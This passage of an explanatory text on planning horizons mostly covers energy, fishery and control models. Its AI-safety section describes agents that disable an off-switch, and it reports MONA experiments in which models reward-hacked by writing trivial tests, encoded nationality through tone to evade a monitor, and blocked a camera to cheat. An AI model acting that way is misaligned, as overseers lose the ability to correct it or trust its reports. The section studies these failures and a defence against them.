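A planner needs to look further ahead when the stocks it manages change more slowly. The wind farm described earlier becomes cheaper than the gas plant only after 14 years, so a planner who looks ten years ahead will choose gas, and will choose it again whenever a plant needs replacing, however many years the objective covers. Too little foresight therefore distorts decisions throughout the plan, while a cut-off date distorts only those in its last years.

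### The same energy system with more and less foresight

Energy modellers vary foresight deliberately, and Ruiz Manuel and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Under perfect foresight, a model solves for all years at once, with full information about future prices and policies. Under limited foresight, it solves a series of shorter windows, which may overlap, and carries the plants it has built from one window to the next. A myopic model solves each investment period separately. Of the 308 single-model studies in their review, 219 used perfect foresight, 35 were myopic, five used limited foresight and 46 were unclear about their approach. Only three compared approaches directly.

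Limited computing power forces a trade-off between foresight and detail, so a modeller usually has to choose between looking ahead to 2050 and capturing a windless week in January. The median study with perfect foresight divided the year into 16 time steps and treated its whole territory as one region, while the median study with shorter foresight used 2,920 steps and nine regions.

In *Implications of Limited Foresight and Sequential Decision Making*, one of the three direct comparisons, Keppo and Strubegger (2009) ran a model of the world's energy system to 2100. One run had perfect foresight, while the other planned 30 years at a time and revised its plan every ten years. Both minimised cost under the same assumptions about demand, technology and resources, and neither had a climate target.

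The short-sighted run used cheap oil faster and built up alternatives later. Its plan computed in 2050 included 244 exajoules of oil use in 2070, but when the run reached 2070, only 162 exajoules were justified. By 2100 it burned over 50% more coal than the far-sighted run and emitted about 20% more greenhouse gas, while the far-sighted run had almost 40% more nuclear power. Oil cost about $120 a barrel in the short-sighted run and $90 in the far-sighted one, in 1990 dollars. The far-sighted run's results required energy investments 3% to 4% higher in the earlier decades.

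Some of the damage spread between sectors. With too little nuclear capacity, the short-sighted system burned more plant matter for electricity, which left less to make ethanol for vehicles. In 2100, methanol, by then made mainly from coal, supplied 52% of its transport fuel, compared with 31% under perfect foresight. The planner could revise its plans every decade, but its earlier choices had put the better option out of reach, a problem known as lock-in. Its thirty-year foresight was also longer than is usual in politics.

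*Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini, 2024) models European electricity and heating from 2022 to 2050, with a carbon budget of 9.9 gigatonnes and a heavy penalty for exceeding it. The short-sighted planner has four years of foresight, roughly one election cycle. The study separately varies the planner's foresight and whether new technology can spread at any speed or only as fast as the industry's accumulated expertise allows.

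The planner exceeded the emissions budget only when it had both short foresight and slow deployment. With perfect foresight and slow deployment, it started early enough to stay within the budget. With short foresight and unlimited deployment, it responded late but could build everything at once. With both short foresight and slow deployment, it emitted about 1.3 gigatonnes a year at first, a rate that would use up the budget in less than eight years, and didn't foresee the limit until 2025. It passed the limit around 2030 and ended 26% over.

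The planner with short foresight and slow deployment produced electricity that was 8% cheaper in 2024 than that of a planner with neither limit, but 59% more expensive in 2050. Its system cost 23% more over the whole period. It also ended with over 60% more renewable capacity, much of it underused, and with stranded fossil-fuel plants. Because the comparison changes both foresight and deployment speed, these gaps can't be attributed to short foresight alone, though they often are. A comparison with historical emissions has the same problem. Europe emitted 9.5 gigatonnes from 2016 to 2021, closer to the 10.5 of the planner with both limits than to the 6.8 of the planner with neither. This is consistent with short foresight, but also with slow deployment.

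Ten years of foresight kept emissions within the budget at a wide range of deployment speeds, but four years were enough if every technology could spread as fast as solar panels have. So the foresight a planner needs depends on how quickly the system can change, much as the safe limit on quota changes depended on how fast the cod stock declined.

Short foresight can also add little to costs. In *Which model features matter?* (2020), costs over 2015 to 2050 were only 1.5% to 2.5% higher in myopic versions of a power-market model than in versions that optimised the whole period. The two kinds of model could reach the same final energy mix by different paths. One likely reason for the small gap is that these models include a carbon price in each period. A myopic planner then pays for each tonne when it is emitted, whereas a carbon budget for the whole period would not seem to constrain the planner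 until it had nearly run out.

### Knowing the future and caring about it

In these models, a planner with perfect foresight gives weight to later years and also has exact information about them. Real planners can give weight to later years without having that information. If turbines are going to get cheaper, the modelled planner waits to buy them, although in reality turbines get cheaper partly because people buy them. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues call this waiting opportunistic investment behaviour.

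Heuberger, Staffell and colleagues, in *Impact of myopia and disruptive events in power systems planning*, measured the cost of waiting for a technology that never arrives. In their model of the British power system, planners had to reach zero carbon by 2050. Some could use existing options such as carbon capture and large batteries early on, while others held out for the "unicorn technology". Waiting raised total costs by 40% under perfect foresight and by 61% under myopic planning. (The abstract assigns the figures this way, but the scenario labels in the body are inconsistent.) Most of the extra cost therefore came from refusing the available technology, which also raised costs for far-sighted planners.

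If the unicorn did arrive in 2035, the myopic planner built less of it, having already filled the system with wind farms, solar panels and cables to other countries. So a planner can lose by not looking far enough ahead, or by acting on a confident forecast that turns out wrong.

Foresight can also fade gradually. Koutsandreas and Keppo, in *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy*, modelled a planner for the Greek power sector who sees every year to 2070 but applies higher discount rates to more distant years. Each year, the planner draws up a new plan with the discount rates shifted forward to match. When the rates rose slowly at first and carbon prices were the only climate policy, early plans contained up to ten times more gas-fired generation in 2050 than the planner finally used, and the planner repeatedly revised the planned amount as 2050 approached.

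When discount rates jumped early, costs more than about 15 years away counted for almost nothing, and the planner neglected wind for so long that it couldn't build enough in time. A fixed carbon budget narrowed the differences between planners, because the model assigned any breach an infinite cost, which no discount rate can shrink.

### Letting someone else supply the future

In backward induction, later periods affect the current choice only through the term R_{t+1}(s′). An optimiser that maximises only the present period's reward could therefore make the same choices as a far-sighted one if someone else computed that term and added it to the reward.

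*Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) modelled a highly renewable electricity system with only 96 hours of foresight, far too short to save energy for winter. The storage operators therefore bid as though stored energy had a fixed value. Because that value was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the average price of electricity rose by 32%, from €95.4 to €126.2 per megawatt-hour. The study still concludes that such a system can operate without long foresight.

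Mannhardt and colleagues did the same with carbon. They took the carbon prices implied by the runs with perfect foresight, gave them to the planner with four years of foresight, and removed the budget. Prices from the run in which technology could spread instantly rose from €43 a tonne in 2022 to €168 in 2050. With those prices, the short-sighted planner exceeded the budget by 29% to 83%, depending on how fast technology could really spread. Prices from runs that included the limits on deployment were far higher, rising from €107 to €418 in the central case, and kept the excess below 10%.

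The short-sighted planner minimised its costs correctly in every run. The runs differed in the quality of the forecast on which the price was based, and the planner could not detect that the first forecast was wrong.

### The safety case for short foresight

Some AI researchers want to limit how far ahead AI systems plan. They argue that long plans give an agent reasons to gain resources and resist correction, whatever its goal. The far-sighted planner protects the common pool because it plans to harvest it later, and it would have the same reason to protect its own control of the boats.

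Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off after the current step. Disabling the switch would reduce its reward by 2 units. An agent with a horizon of k steps expects to gain 0.1 × (k − 1) units from disabling the switch, which is more than 2 only when k is above 21. An agent with a ten-step horizon would therefore leave the switch alone. But if disabling the switch reduced its reward by only 0.1 units, an agent with a three-step horizon would do it. A shorter horizon weakens the incentive to disable the switch, but only a one-step horizon removes it.

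The second premise is that people find long plans harder to check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can interfere with the checks on later ones, and trial and error can lead an agent into situations that no person has seen. Its example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder until the game showed that it was brilliant. In Go, the final score shows whether a plan worked. But where the reward itself may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan that scores well is a discovery or a way of cheating.

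The premise that several steps are harder to judge than one step of similar length is plausible, but it rests more on examples than on measurement. Farquhar and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and they accept that a single step with very large effects is also hard to judge.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) add a third premise, that tests will probably fail to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to behave well in a test if good behaviour gets it deployed. They argue that long-term planning agents in general, including those built without reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build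 them. *Position* (2025) would base regulation on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously, which a regulator can probably observe more easily than how far ahead an agent plans.

The ban is awkward to apply to a whole society because fisheries, aquifers and power grids need planning decades ahead, and under this argument a capable AI system shouldn't do that planning. If people accept all three premises, they have to do the long-term planning themselves and leave the short-term decisions to the AI.

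### MONA

That division of labour is the idea behind MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises

r(s_t, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards, discounted by γ.

MONA trains it to maximise

r(s_t, a) + A(s_t, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help later on. Approval replaces the term R_{t+1}(s′) in backward induction. The overseer has to give it without looking at what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to take actions that pay off much later, but only when the overseer can see in advance why they would.

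Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to score highly in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on hidden, more thorough tests. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer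 at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the model decided on loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

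In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still encoded nationality covertly. This complicates the usual explanation that the model learned to hide it because of the monitor. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

Both of these tasks had only two steps. The third, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer plans in a small toy grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The game ends if a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so only an agent that counts later rewards has a reason to learn it.

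*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data released with the original study. With ordinary training, a small neural network cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

That approval was nearly ideal because it was calculated from a policy that already solved the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, a one-step agent often failed to finish the task. Letting the agent optimise over a few more steps restored its performance, but with too many steps the cheating returned. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon gave good results without cheating.

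Heath replaced the ideal approval with forecasts from two simple trained classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each configuration once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or just too weak for the agent to learn from.

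### What a forecaster would never approve

MONA gives up some performance by design. An agent that maximises total reward will, almost by definition, collect more reward than one that doesn't, and a MONA agent would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's surprising move because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss, but in 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

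For a whole society, both sides of this trade-off are larger. A strategy that no expert would have thought of might save a fishery, and under MONA nobody would learn what they had missed. But a society can't first test a baffling 30-year plan on a copy of itself, and if the plan turns out to exploit a flaw in the welfare measure, there may be nothing left to restore. Giving up some unexpected gains seems reasonable where a mistake would destroy a stock that can't recover. The case for doing so is weaker when people can easily reverse a policy.

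### The overseer's horizon becomes the boundary

A one-step agent doesn't plan for later years itself, so the overseer's forecast determines how much of the future affects its choices. If the forecast covers ten years of a power plant's running costs, the agent will build gas plants, just as it would if it planned ten years ahead itself. If the overseer of the common pool cares only about the official 20-round score, it will approve of stripping the pool in round 20.

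The forecast doesn't always have to be accurate. In round 1 of the common-pool game, an agent that holds back gives up 2 units of catch and preserves stock worth 40 units of later catch per agent. An overseer who underestimates that later value by 90% still credits the agent with 4 units, which is more than the 2 it gives up, so the agent holds back. The carbon prices needed a more accurate forecast, because ignoring one fact about how industries grow was enough to break the budget.

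Overseers could put more effort into forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. But they warn that traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and bet on it without telling anyone that the agent was cheating.

Checking forecasts against results creates another problem. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each application, and the resulting score served as approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Approval based on outcomes rewards whatever worked, including tricks nobody understood, and at the extreme it turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. But a government can hardly ignore how its past policies turned out. Whenever officials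 revise their forecasts based on the results of an agent's earlier policies, they bring back some of that outcome feedback, so they would have to ask why a policy worked before approving similar ones.

### Long-term behaviour from one-step training

Even with a good overseer, training on one step at a time doesn't guarantee that a system will have only one-step aims. The proof covers the incentives that the objective creates, but a system can acquire aims from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. One-step training can also produce behaviour that extends over many steps. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learned from the writing of people who planned ahead. A model that has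 learned how people plan could use that ability to pursue goals that no overseer approved. If a system advises on a country's budget every year, even a faint preference for such goals would have many chances to influence its advice.

The agent also still has an incentive to raise its approval for the current step by making today's proposal sound better than it is, although it gains nothing from a scheme that would win approval next year. An overseer can test a piece of code by running it, but the evidence on a pension reform may take 40 years to arrive, so the agent has more scope to win approval through persuasion.

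A step can be short in time and still have long-lasting effects. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which one action could do unacceptable harm. This is fairly easy in a conversation or a web search, but one vote can authorise a dam that stands for a century, and one signature can sell the water rights to an aquifer. An overseer would have to break such decisions into smaller stages that people can check and reverse, but some decisions can't be split this way.

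Selection between systems can also reintroduce a longer horizon. Suppose many villages each have their own common pool of fish and a one-step agent to run it. By chance, some agents strip the pool and others hold back. If a ministry copies whichever agent has the highest total catch after one round, stripping spreads, because those agents lead by 4 to 2. After two rounds the agents tie, and after three the restrained ones lead by 6 to 4. Reviewing the agents every three rounds would therefore spread agents that conserve fish, although none of them was trained to look beyond the current round. The same reviews would also favour any agent that happened to make itself hard to replace.

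## Repairs to the horizon and tests of whether it matters

Reviews every three rounds favour restraint because an agent that strips the pool is still in charge when the catch fails. A designer can encourage the same restraint in a single round by rewarding the agent for the fish left in the water at the end. This reward is the terminal value V in the general objective, and is the most direct repair for an end effect.

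### Paying for the fish that remain

Take the last round of the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, with a full pool and a fraction c of the agents holding back. A share c/2 of the pool's capacity stays in the water, and regrowth raises it to 1.5c − 0.5c². If a unit of catch counts 1 and a unit of stock after regrowth earns a credit p, the round scores

1 − c/2 + p(1.5c − 0.5c²)

as a share of capacity. A small increase in c costs 1/2 per unit in catch and adds 1.5 − c per unit in stock. The two effects balance at

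c = 1.5 − 1/(2p).

For any p up to 1/3, the formula gives zero or less, so the group still strips the pool. When p is 1 or more, everyone holds back and the pool stays full. At p = 0.5, half the agents hold back, the group catches 3 per agent instead of 2, and the pool starts the next round 62.5% full.

These stock levels match those from discounting in the endless game, with p in place of the discount factor γ. A planner who plays forever with γ = 0.9 keeps the pool 97.1% full, and so does one who stops after this round with a credit of p = 0.9. The credit therefore replaces the problem of choosing a horizon with that of choosing p, which sets how patient the plan is.

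Giving every fish left in the pool the same credit, p, also undervalues the fish in a badly depleted stock. With p = 0.5, the group gains 1 unit of catch per agent in the last round, but its successors lose about 2 per agent if they hold back until the pool has refilled. Each fish is worth more to the successors when fewer remain, and the last few are worth all later catches because an empty pool never regrows.

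The credit also has to rise with the price of the catch. At p = 0.6, two thirds of the agents hold back. If the price of fish doubles in the final year and the credit stays the same, the credit is worth only 0.3 relative to the catch, and the group strips the pool.

Setting p too high does no harm in this game, because holding back is the most cautious action and the pool can't grow beyond its capacity. In a growth model, however, too much credit for capital would lead the planner to cut consumption in the final years to build unneeded factories.

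### Crediting a power plant for its unused years

Energy modellers use a similar credit, called a salvage value, for plants that outlive the plan. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues give a common formula for it:

salvage value = I × [1 − ((1 + d)^n − 1) / ((1 + d)^L − 1)].

Here I is the cost of building the plant, L its lifetime in years, n the number of years it runs before the cut-off, and d the discount rate. A plant whose life ends before the cut-off gets nothing back. A plant with a 30-year life, built ten years before the cut-off, gets back 67% of its cost at a discount rate of zero, 81% at 5% and 90% at 10%.

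The formula calculates salvage value like the unpaid balance on a mortgage, with the discount rate as the interest rate. After ten years of a 30-year loan, a borrower who pays no interest has paid off a third. At 5% interest, the borrower has paid off only 19%, because the early payments go mostly to interest. The size of the credit therefore depends on the discount rate, even though the credit was supposed to make that rate matter less near the cut-off.

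The date of the credit also matters. If the model subtracts 81% of the plant's price in the year of construction, the plan's net cost is only 19% of the price for a third of the plant's life. If the model applies the credit ten years later, when the plan ends, discounting reduces the credit to 50% of the price, so the net cost is the other 50%.

In the earlier comparison of a wind farm and a gas plant, a salvage value removes the end effect completely. Both plants last 25 years and there is no discounting, so if they are built ten years before the horizon ends, the salvage value credits 60% of each plant's building cost. The wind farm then costs 500 (1,000 to build, less 600, plus 100 to run) and the gas plant 720. Without the credit, the gas plant was cheaper, at 900 against 1,100.

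Annuities also give this result. The model turns the building cost into equal yearly payments, as if the owner had taken out a loan, and counts only the payments due before the cut-off. Without interest, the wind farm costs 40 a year, or 400 over ten years. The payments must be spread over the plant's whole life. If a modeller spreads them over only the years left in the plan, the full cost falls before the cut-off and the end effect comes back.

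Both methods value a plant by what it cost, which can differ greatly from what it will be worth. A gas plant built in 2040 gets 60% of its cost back in 2050 even if a ban on fossil fuels takes effect the next day. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues suspect that annuities, like salvage values, leave some end effects in place. They expect more trouble in models with long-term storage, ageing equipment or a carbon budget, since a credit for building costs doesn't cover these. Some modellers seem to agree. Of the 15 studies that ran the model past the year of interest, nine used software that already included salvage values and two used software with annuities.

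### Required stocks and longer runs

A planner can require a minimum at the end of the horizon instead of pricing what remains. In Schmidt's model of hydrogen storage, the planner chooses a starting level for July and has to return to it by the end of the following June. Each missing megawatt-hour costs €100,000 and hydrogen above the target earns nothing, so the value of another megawatt-hour falls from €100,000 to zero at the target.

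This distorts the months before the deadline. As June approaches, hydrogen becomes very valuable whenever the store risks missing the target, even though the worst of winter has passed. Once the store is on course to meet it, there is no reason to save extra hydrogen for the next winter. Schmidt expects that a model with no last month would start stockpiling earlier and that hydrogen's value would change more gradually between seasons.

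A fixed target suits a stock with a known danger level, such as a fish population that collapses below a certain size. It protects the last fish, which a constant price per fish undervalues. But missing the target by one fish counts as failure, a surplus of a million fish adds no value, and someone still has to choose the level.

Running the model for longer and discarding the extra years avoids the need to set a price or a target. If the wind farm needs 14 years to become cheaper than the gas plant, a study of the power system in 2050 should run until about 2064. The extra years need their own assumptions about demand, prices and technology, and they take computing time. Schmidt describes an energy model by Hole and colleagues that removed the end date by using an endless discounted horizon, but this required a much coarser picture of how the system runs from hour to hour.

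### Planning again after every step

With a rolling horizon, the controller plans N steps ahead but replans after each step, so it never reaches the end of a plan. Grüne, Semmler and Stieler (2015), in *Using Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Dynamic Decision Problems in Economics*, prove that as N grows, this method's total score approaches the best possible score over an unlimited horizon.

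With strong discounting, stopping at period N causes little error because later periods hardly count. The bound on this error is proportional to γ^N, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 and N = 10, γ^N is still about 0.6, so the bound guarantees very little. Yet in a growth model with a known solution, a ten-step horizon came within about one part in 100 million of the best score.

It did so well because of the turnpike property, which makes the first step of a ten-step plan almost the same as the first step of an endless one. A second proof relies on this property. It also requires that the best endless path settles at the steady state, and that small changes in the stock near that state have small effects on the score.

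Too short a horizon can lead the system to the wrong steady state. Grüne and colleagues tested a model of a firm that can end up either small or large, depending on where it starts. Growth requires years of investment before it pays. With a horizon of ten steps, every simulated firm ended up small. With 35 steps, some grew large, but it took about 50 steps to reproduce the correct division between the two outcomes. Replanning didn't help the ten-step firms, because each new plan was too short to include the reward for growth.

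A short horizon can also bring a limit into the controller's plan too late. In a larger model of growth and climate change, Grüne and colleagues capped public debt and used a horizon of 15 steps, but debt exceeded the cap. They suggest that by the time the controller's forecast reached the cap, no remaining action could keep debt below it. Horizons of 30 and 50 steps kept debt within lower caps, and higher caps required longer horizons.

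When a long horizon takes too much computing, the recommended fix is to add a terminal value or require each plan to end at the best steady state. This works only if someone already knows that state. In one model, the controller failed to find it with any practical horizon, so it was worked out separately and built into the plans.

### When replanning postpones for ever

A rolling horizon can also fail however long it is. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A machine costs 1 per step while idle and 1 to start. Once running, it alternates between a step that costs nothing and a step that costs 1.5. This averages 0.75 per step, less than idling, so the machine should start at once.

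Suppose the controller plans three steps ahead. Starting the machine now costs 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5, while waiting one step and then starting it costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the controller waits. It faces the same comparison at every step, so it never starts the machine. If it plans four steps ahead, starting now costs 2.5 and waiting costs 3.5, so it starts the machine. The controller starts the machine with every even horizon but never with an odd horizon of three or more steps, even one of 1,001.

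The controller waits at odd horizons because waiting makes the plan stop just after a free step and before the expensive one. The end effect therefore changes the start of the plan, which is the only part the controller carries out. Hutter's agent put off its reward for ever because a later reward was always larger. Here waiting brings no benefit, and it appears to save money only because of where the plan stops.

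The problem arises when a system runs best in a cycle rather than a steady state. Many real systems have cycles, such as crop rotations or the daily rhythm of a power grid. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2020), in *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control*, show that requiring each plan to end on the best cycle isn't enough, because the controller can still choose where on the cycle to end. If the controller carries out a full cycle of steps before replanning, the machine starts. They consider this unsuitable for long cycles. A controller on a yearly cycle, for example, would have to follow its plan for a year before it could respond to new information.

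Schwenkel and colleagues change the time weights instead. The first step of an N-step plan gets a weight of 1, the second (N − 1)/N, and so on down to 1/N for the last. With three steps, the weighted total is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 for starting now and 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67 for waiting. The machine picks the lower total, so it starts. In their example, this works at every horizon. These weights give the same score as averaging the plan's totals over every cut-off date from 1 to N, so no single end date determines the first step.

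The method uses these weights only for planning, and its goal is still the lowest long-run average cost without discounting. Schwenkel and colleagues prove that it gets as close to that goal as desired when N is large enough, provided that leaving the best cycle always adds to the cost and that the system can reach the cycle in a limited time. Exponential weights wouldn't give the same guarantee, because their total stays finite however long the plan is. The gain from reaching the best cycle may therefore never outweigh the cost of getting there.

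### How far ahead is far enough

Operations researchers call a planning horizon a "forecast horizon" if nothing that happens after it could change the planner's immediate decisions.

Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, devised an exact test for energy stores that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The operator solves the same planning problem twice, first requiring the store to finish as empty as possible and then as full as possible. If both runs leave the store at the same level at the end of the first day, the horizon is long enough for that day's decisions.

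Two runs are enough, one requiring the store to end empty and the other requiring it to end full, because these are the extreme final levels. Later prices can affect today's plan only through the level at which the store should finish. Prat and colleagues prove that for any final level, there is a best path that lies between the paths from these two runs. If those two paths meet at the end of the first day, every path between them must pass through the same point.

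In the common pool, where looking two rounds ahead is enough, the test gives the right answer. With one round to plan, a group that must end with an empty pool depletes it, while a group that must end with a full pool holds back. With two rounds, both groups hold back in the first round.

Prat and colleagues applied the test to Danish electricity prices from late 2024, with decisions fixed one day at a time. Operators often plan 48 hours ahead, but this was frequently too short for stores that fill in 12 hours and always far too short for those that take 56 hours. The longest horizon required was 410 hours, or about 17 days. The table gives the profit each store lost over three months compared with using a long enough horizon.

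| Store | Plan one day, return to the starting level | Plan two days ahead | Plan five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, inefficient | 41% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Slow | 36% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Slow, leaking 1% an hour | 127% | 49% | 0.2% |

The required final level gave the worst results for every store. The leaking store should stay nearly empty most of the time, but the target kept returning it to half full, and it lost money. A five-day horizon did almost as well as the full forecast horizon, even where passing the test required a longer one. A horizon that fails the test may therefore still be good enough in practice.

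The horizon length needed depends on the order of future prices as well as their size. For one day in January 2024, the fast store needed a horizon of 88 hours. Rearranging the same later prices gave requirements from 36 to 91 hours. So a designer can't set a safe horizon once from the store's technical data.

Sometimes no horizon passes the test. Take a store that can fill or empty in one step but loses a fifth of the energy. Today's price is €100, and all later prices will be between €80 and €100. Selling now and buying the energy back later would lose money, and so would waiting to sell at a lower price. Whether to sell today therefore depends on whether the store should end up full or empty, no matter how far away the end is. Prat and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss in such cases, but it is very conservative. In one example, the limit was 24 times the profit at stake, and the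 actual loss was zero.

The test also assumes the forecast within the horizon is correct. It can show that prices after day five don't matter, but not that the prices predicted for day four are right.

Shapiro proved in 1968 that, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, the first decision in a long enough optimal plan is also optimal for an endless one. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* gives an upper bound on the length required. A simple version of such a bound follows from the discount factor γ. If each period's reward lies between 0 and 1, all rewards after period N are worth at most γ^N/(1 − γ) in total. If the best first action in an N-period plan beats every other by more than that, it is also the best first action in an endless plan.

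With 100 periods, a lead of 0.12 is enough when γ = 0.95, but when γ = 0.99 the lead has to exceed 37, more than a third of the highest total the plan could reach. This kind of guarantee helps less as the planner becomes more patient, and without discounting there is no guarantee.

*A Tractable Framework for Analyzing a Class of Nonstationary Markov Models* (Maliar, Maliar and colleagues, 2020) recommends a numerical check for models too complicated for a proof. The check is to solve the model with different end dates and final conditions and see whether the early decisions change. In a simple growth model, plans of 15 and 25 periods began almost exactly like one with no end date.

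The check can also expose a model in which no finite plan is reliable. Maliar and colleagues give the example of a standard model of monetary policy, in which a central bank's announcement about the future affects the economy today, and the effect doesn't fade however distant the date. The computer still produces a finite-horizon solution, but it isn't a valid approximation to the infinite-horizon one. Unlike the two-run test for storage, this check covers only the endings someone tries.

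### Rankings that hold for many time weights

All of these tests take the time weights as given and check whether the plan is long enough. But people may disagree about the weights. Time dominance identifies cases where one policy beats another for a whole class of weights, so people can agree on the policy without settling that disagreement.

The simplest class contains all weights that never rise with time. Using the running totals D_T of the difference stream (A's readings minus B's), A's lead can be written as

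Σ w_t · d_t = Σ (w_T − w_{T+1}) · D_T,

where the weight after the last period is zero. None of the brackets is negative, so A scores at least as high as B under all such weights if no running total is negative. If some running total is negative, a cut-off at that date makes B the winner. Checking every cut-off date therefore settles the question for every exponential and hyperbolic discounter as well.

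Narrowing the class of weights allows more rankings. Suppose A's readings minus B's are +3, −4 and +2 over three years. The running totals are 3, −1 and 1, so A loses if the count stops after two years. But A wins under any weights that fall by smaller and smaller steps, as they do in exponential and hyperbolic discounting, because the weighted gains in the first and third years together outweigh the loss in the second.

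Simon Dietz and Nicoleta Anca Matei extended this idea to risky policies in *Spaces for Agreement* (2016) and applied it to climate change. They looked for combinations of time preferences and attitudes to risk under which everyone would choose the same policy. Cutting emissions costs money before it brings benefits, so its running totals start out negative, and somebody who cares only about the next few years wouldn't choose it. Dietz and Matei therefore also used a weaker test that leaves out extreme preferences, and found that nearly everyone else would choose even tough emissions targets.

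This result is useful for public decisions because people with quite different discount rates can support the same target. Someone must still judge which preferences are too extreme to count, as with any policy that involves a sacrifice at the start.

In *Robust longterm comparisons*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes cases in which the discount rate cancels out. The condition is that the effects of two options keep the same ratio in every period. If option A changes welfare in period t by a_t, option B changes it by b_t, and a_t = k · b_t with the same k throughout, then

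Σ w_t · a_t = k · Σ w_t · b_t.

If B does any good in total, A does k times as much, whatever the weights.

For example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving a danger this year. Option A would raise welfare in every later year by 2% if humanity survives, and option B would raise the chance of survival to 81%. In each later year, A adds 1.6% of that year's welfare to the expected total and B adds 1%. A is therefore 1.6 times as good as B, whether one discounts at 5% a year, doesn't discount, or stops counting in 2100.

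The discount rate doesn't cancel if the two effects are distributed differently over time. If A's improvement took 50 years to arrive, an impatient person could prefer B. Even when the rate cancels in the comparison between A and B, it still affects whether either is worth a sacrifice today, because a higher rate shrinks benefits spread over centuries more than it shrinks a sacrifice made this year.

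### What a designer can report

Where no repair or test settles the choice of horizon, a designer can at least help readers judge it by publishing the period and weights used, the state in which the policy leaves the system, and the values at which the recommendation would change. The table gives these facts for three of the examples used so far.

| Recommendation | Horizon and weights | State left behind | Where the recommendation changes |
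|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the common pool in round 20 | 20 rounds, equal weights, no terminal value | An empty pool | Some agents should hold back once a unit of remaining stock is worth more than a third of a unit of catch, and all of them once it is worth a full unit |
| Fish the lake hard in the first year | Three years, equal weights, no terminal value | A stock that yields 8 a year instead of 10 | Moderate fishing wins if more than four years count |
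| Build gas plants from about 2037 | Until 2050, equal weights, no salvage value | New gas plants that cost 60 a year to run, where wind farms would cost 10 | Wind wins if more than 14 years of a plant's life count |

For a trained system, these values rarely come from a formula. The designers of a tax planner that learned over 1,000 steps, for instance, could state its discount factor of 0.998 and record how many trees were still bare at the end. They could then train it again over 2,000 steps and compare the taxes it sets in the first few periods. Training involves chance, so two planners with the same horizon may choose different taxes. The designers would need several runs at each length to tell whether a difference came from the horizon.
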